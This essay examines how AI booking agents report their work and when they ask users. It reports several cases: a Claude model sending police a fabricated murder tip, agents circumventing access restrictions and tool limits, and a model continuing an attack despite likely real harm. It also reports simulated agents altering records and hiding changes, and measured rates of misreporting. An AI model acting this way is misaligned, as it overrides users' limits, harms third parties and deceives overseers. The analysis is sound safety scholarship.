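A forced pause delays good rebookings as well as bad ones. An assistant could direct the traveller's attention better by stating what it checked, what it guessed and what it left unfinished. It already has this information, which the traveller would otherwise have to look for. But the statement helps only if it is accurate, which depends largely on how the developer trains the assistant.

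### What the developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) dates from January, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the changes line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains how the company wants models to handle vague instructions.

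On the five points that matter most to someone judging an assistant, the companies ask for similar things:

| Aim | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| State uncertainty | Express as much confidence as the evidence supports | Be truthful about what the model knows and is unsure of |
| Avoid unwanted dependence | Don't encourage reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
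| Stay within the task | Do only what the user has asked for and authorised | Control side effects, and don't get round a restriction by delegating |
| Ask first | Pause before a destructive step if an answer is worth the delay | Check when the user might not endorse the request on reflection |
| Report honestly | Say what was and wasn't done, including mistakes | Be truthful about what the model does, and keep its actions legible |

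Anthropic says it emphasizes honesty because people will need to trust what increasingly capable AIs say about themselves and the world (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

The documents differ more in method than in aims. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. Outsiders can check whether a system followed a rule more easily than whether it showed good judgement. For example, anyone with an agent's logs can see whether it got round a restriction by passing the job to another agent. But good judgement may be more valuable in situations that no rule covers.

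OpenAI's revision also changed who can relax the limits on side effects. Controlling side effects used to be a root-level principle, which only OpenAI can set, but it is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit. The effect on the traveller depends largely on what counts as an override. An assistant might take "get me on that Sunday flight whatever it takes" as permission to give up the return leg.

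OpenAI also limits how far a model may act on its own idea of what the user really wants. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it must not act as if they had already made the decision it predicts they would eventually make. An assistant that expects the traveller to hate a 6 a.m. departure should therefore mention the time rather than quietly book the noon flight.

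### How often do agents misreport what they did?

These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, and the published measurements of what models actually do are hard to compare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card (the company's report of its tests) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives one of the lowest figures: Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000 completions (0.0002%). A completion is a single output from the model, and a task may need dozens.

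OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, reports a figure about 10,000 times higher. OpenAI used an automated monitor to look for responses that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3.

The companies counted different things in different traffic, and the word "clearly" in Anthropic's category probably excludes many doubtful cases. Their figures therefore don't show that one company's model is 10,000 times more honest.

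The traveller can't learn from either figure how often "refund requested" will be false. Suppose the assistant clicks the refund button, the page fails to load, and the assistant reports the request as sent. The assistant may not have been dishonest, but the traveller still has no refund. Such mistakes could be far more common than lies. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports tend to resemble their plans, which gives some reason to expect these mistakes. A more useful measure for users would be the share of claims in final reports that conflict with the agent's log.

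Figures on overreach need similar caution. In the same monitoring, Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, whereas 19.2% of runs in Zhang and colleagues' tests included unauthorised actions. Most of the outputs Anthropic monitored probably involved no temptation to overstep, but every one of Zhang's tests did. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to an average step, and the higher figure is more useful for tasks where the easiest method is one the user would have forbidden.

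Tests can make bad behaviour more likely in other ways. In one set, testers wrote the beginning of the model's response. Mythos Preview then acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are useful for comparing the two models but are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as saying that, in practice, Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking permission and, in rare instances, sent unauthorised emails to complete a task.

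Agents can also misreport on purpose, at least in simulations. In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. The studies give developers specific behaviours to look for, but they can't show how often users would encounter them.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Lund, 2026). The model had made up an eyewitness account, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Sends Fake Murder Tip To Philadelphia Police* (Charles, 2026). The tip was marked as spam (*Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*, O'Mara, 2026).

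The model sent the false tip during a test by Anthropic. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* (2026) explains that the model was told to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On a literal reading, it did what it was told, so a rule to "stay within the task" gives little protection when the task is this loose. A rule about side effects would have covered the case better, because a made-up tip could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person whatever the instructions were.

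The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Anthropic sorted them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using URL-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching webpages.

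Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and notified each agency.

The last two categories are closer to what might happen on an ordinary errand. In both, an agent met a barrier and found a way around it instead of reporting that it couldn't do the job. Anthropic says in the constitution that it would much rather Claude admit that it sees no way to do a task than subvert a safeguard. A traveller's assistant would face the same choice if the airline's site refused an online change to a saver fare. Reporting the refusal leaves the decision with the traveller. If the assistant instead got the change through by entering a false reason for travel, the traveller might receive the right ticket and a report that mentions no problem.

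The false tip took about two months to come to light, according to Charles. Police called Anthropic's delay in notifying the city "unacceptable" (PhillyVoice, *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case*, 2026). An earlier incident took longer to come to light. In September, Anthropic reported on cases in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises, including one from January that it did not find until August.

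In those cybersecurity cases, Anthropic found that Claude had never tried to hide evidence of its actions, yet the evidence was in the records for about seven months before anyone noticed. An agent can therefore be open about its actions and still go unchecked, even at a company with a professional interest in checking. A traveller who never opens the trace is much less likely to notice what the agent did.

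The September report is also relevant to OpenAI's newly adopted rule that a model should treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a simulation. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not simulated, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but continued the attack.

Anthropic responded to the October cases by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This prevents similar accidents in testing, but it doesn't solve the problem for products whose purpose is to act on live websites.

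### When is it worth stopping to ask?

The traveller only has to know their own plans to answer a clarifying question such as "Do you need to be home before the last train?", but to answer a permission prompt well, they have to spot what might be wrong with an action.

The earlier rule for when to check also works for questions, with *q*, the chance that the assistant's own guess would be wrong, in place of the chance of an error. If the user can answer correctly, asking pays when *q* × *L* > *c*. Suppose each question costs €0.50:

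- The assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that a late arrival would be a problem, and changing the flight afterwards would cost €60. A question is worth €6, so the assistant should ask.
- The assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that the traveller would prefer an aisle seat, but the preference is worth only €1. A question is worth €0.40, so the assistant should pick a seat and mention it.

The assistant is much less sure about the seat than about the arrival time, but only the arrival time is worth asking about. An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level would get at least one of these decisions wrong, because any level high enough to make it ask about the arrival time would also make it ask about the seat.

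Some questions are unnecessary because the assistant can find the answer itself. It doesn't need to ask which fare the traveller bought if it can open the booking confirmation.

Each question may also leave the user with less attention for later ones. If an assistant asks about seats, meals and newsletters before it asks about the return leg, the traveller may answer the important question as hastily as the others. Anthropic recognises in the constitution that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working meanwhile or make its choices clear and reversible.

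Claude Code already stops to ask fairly often. On complex tasks it pauses with a question more often than people interrupt it, and on the most demanding ones it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest, as The Decoder reports from Anthropic's data. Users, as noted earlier, interrupt about 5% to 9% of turns. The most common reasons for Claude's pauses were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of pauses |
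|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Nearly half of the pauses were to offer a choice or clarify a request, where a user might never have known that anything was in doubt. For example, the agent looking up aquarium tickets assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, but it could have checked this with a short question.

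But the figures cover only the questions Claude asked. They don't show how many were worth asking, or how often Claude guessed when it should have stopped to ask. To find out, researchers could give agents requests with a known ambiguity and record the questions they ask and the guesses they get wrong.

An agent's own pauses may matter most on hard tasks, where people supervise less. In Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of actions for simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% for complex ones. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic advises regulators against requiring approval for every action, which it thinks would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer approval requests, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its argument.

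### Does a friendly tone make people check less?

An assistant's manner might affect how closely people examine its answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this with 199 people, who each answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions were ones chatbots tend to get wrong, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. The chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly.

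Participants were randomly assigned a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm one gave the same answers with emojis and emotional language, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed by offering to explore the topic further. Participants could ask their chatbot more questions, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

The friendly tone had no clear effect on whether people checked answers, and whether the answer was right made no detectable difference either. Most people had a fixed habit, with 82 of the 199 visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The other 54 checked some answers and not others. People who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to visit these sites, but they reported it after the task, so some may have trusted chatbots less because their checks had turned up errors.

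But the experiment can't rule out a large effect of warmth on checking. The estimate for visits to ordinary websites is so imprecise that warmth could plausibly have cut the odds of a visit to a tenth or tripled them.

Warmth seemed to make people agree with the chatbot more. In the statistical model, it roughly doubled the odds that someone would choose the chatbot's answer when that answer was wrong (coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030). A person who would otherwise have agreed with half of the wrong answers would agree with about 67% of them.

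Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect of warmth was significant only for wrong answers. But the coefficient for right answers was almost the same (0.66, p = 0.057), and would raise agreement from 50% to about 66%. The simplest interpretation is that warmth makes people more likely to agree with the system whether it is right or wrong, much as explanations do, rather than specifically hiding errors. Even this is uncertain, because the researchers estimated the effect of warmth in nine statistical models, and a single result at p = 0.030 could well be chance. Warmth did not reliably lower people's accuracy either. With four options, some of the people it swayed might have picked a different wrong answer anyway.

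The links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only 1% of people's visits to ordinary websites, so those who checked almost always looked for their own sources. Visiting more of these sites did not make people more accurate. People who used other AI tools more were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using a second AI to verify answers. However, a given person was no more accurate on questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. People who use several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of question.

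The sample is probably more careful than the public, since most people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension. The "warmth" in the experiment was also only stylistic. An assistant could be considerate without using an emoji or a compliment, for instance by warning the traveller about the last train.

### The last message, rewritten

In the original errand, the assistant reported that it had finished. Suppose its message was "All done! You're flying on Sunday, and your refund is on its way." The traveller can't tell which parts of that the assistant confirmed. A more useful version might read:

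> Your Sunday flight is booked, but I don't know whether the airline will refund the €400 for Friday's. I read the airline's refund page, which promises refunds on flexible fares cancelled more than 24 hours before departure, but I did not open your booking confirmation. I assumed that your Friday ticket was a flexible fare and that you don't need a checked bag. I bought a seat on Sunday's 17:20 flight for €130 with your stored card, then cancelled Friday's flight. The airline's booking page shows the new flight, but I couldn't confirm whether your return flight is unchanged. You can cancel the Sunday seat free of charge until 14:00 tomorrow, but I can't restore Friday's ticket.

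The traveller now has a deadline and two things to look up, the fare type and the return leg. Reading the message takes about half a minute.

Nobody appears to have tested a message like this as a whole, and the support for its parts varies. The line about the refund page has the best evidence. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links helped people reject wrong answers. In another experiment, people judged answers more quickly when they were shown the relevant passages. Both experiments used systems that only answered questions.

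The experiments on first-person hedges also support admitting uncertainty, though again only for answers. As with those hedges, the assistant should use "couldn't confirm" only for things that are more likely to have gone wrong. If it added the phrase to every step as a precaution, the traveller would learn to ignore it.

The evidence for listing assumptions is weaker. People who reviewed agents' work valued such lists, but they did not catch more errors with the final design, which included one.

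The other two parts are untested. Linking each completed action to an outside record seems sensible, since the traveller can then check the booking without relying on the assistant's account. Salerno and colleagues recommend telling users whether they can reverse an action. However, their advice is based on interviews and a survey, and it concerns requests made before the agent acts.

The assistant admits in its message that it assumed a flexible fare, but only after cancelling a ticket it can't restore. If there was even a 5% chance that the traveller held a saver fare, the expected loss from that assumption was €20. The assistant could have removed that risk by opening the booking confirmation before cancelling.
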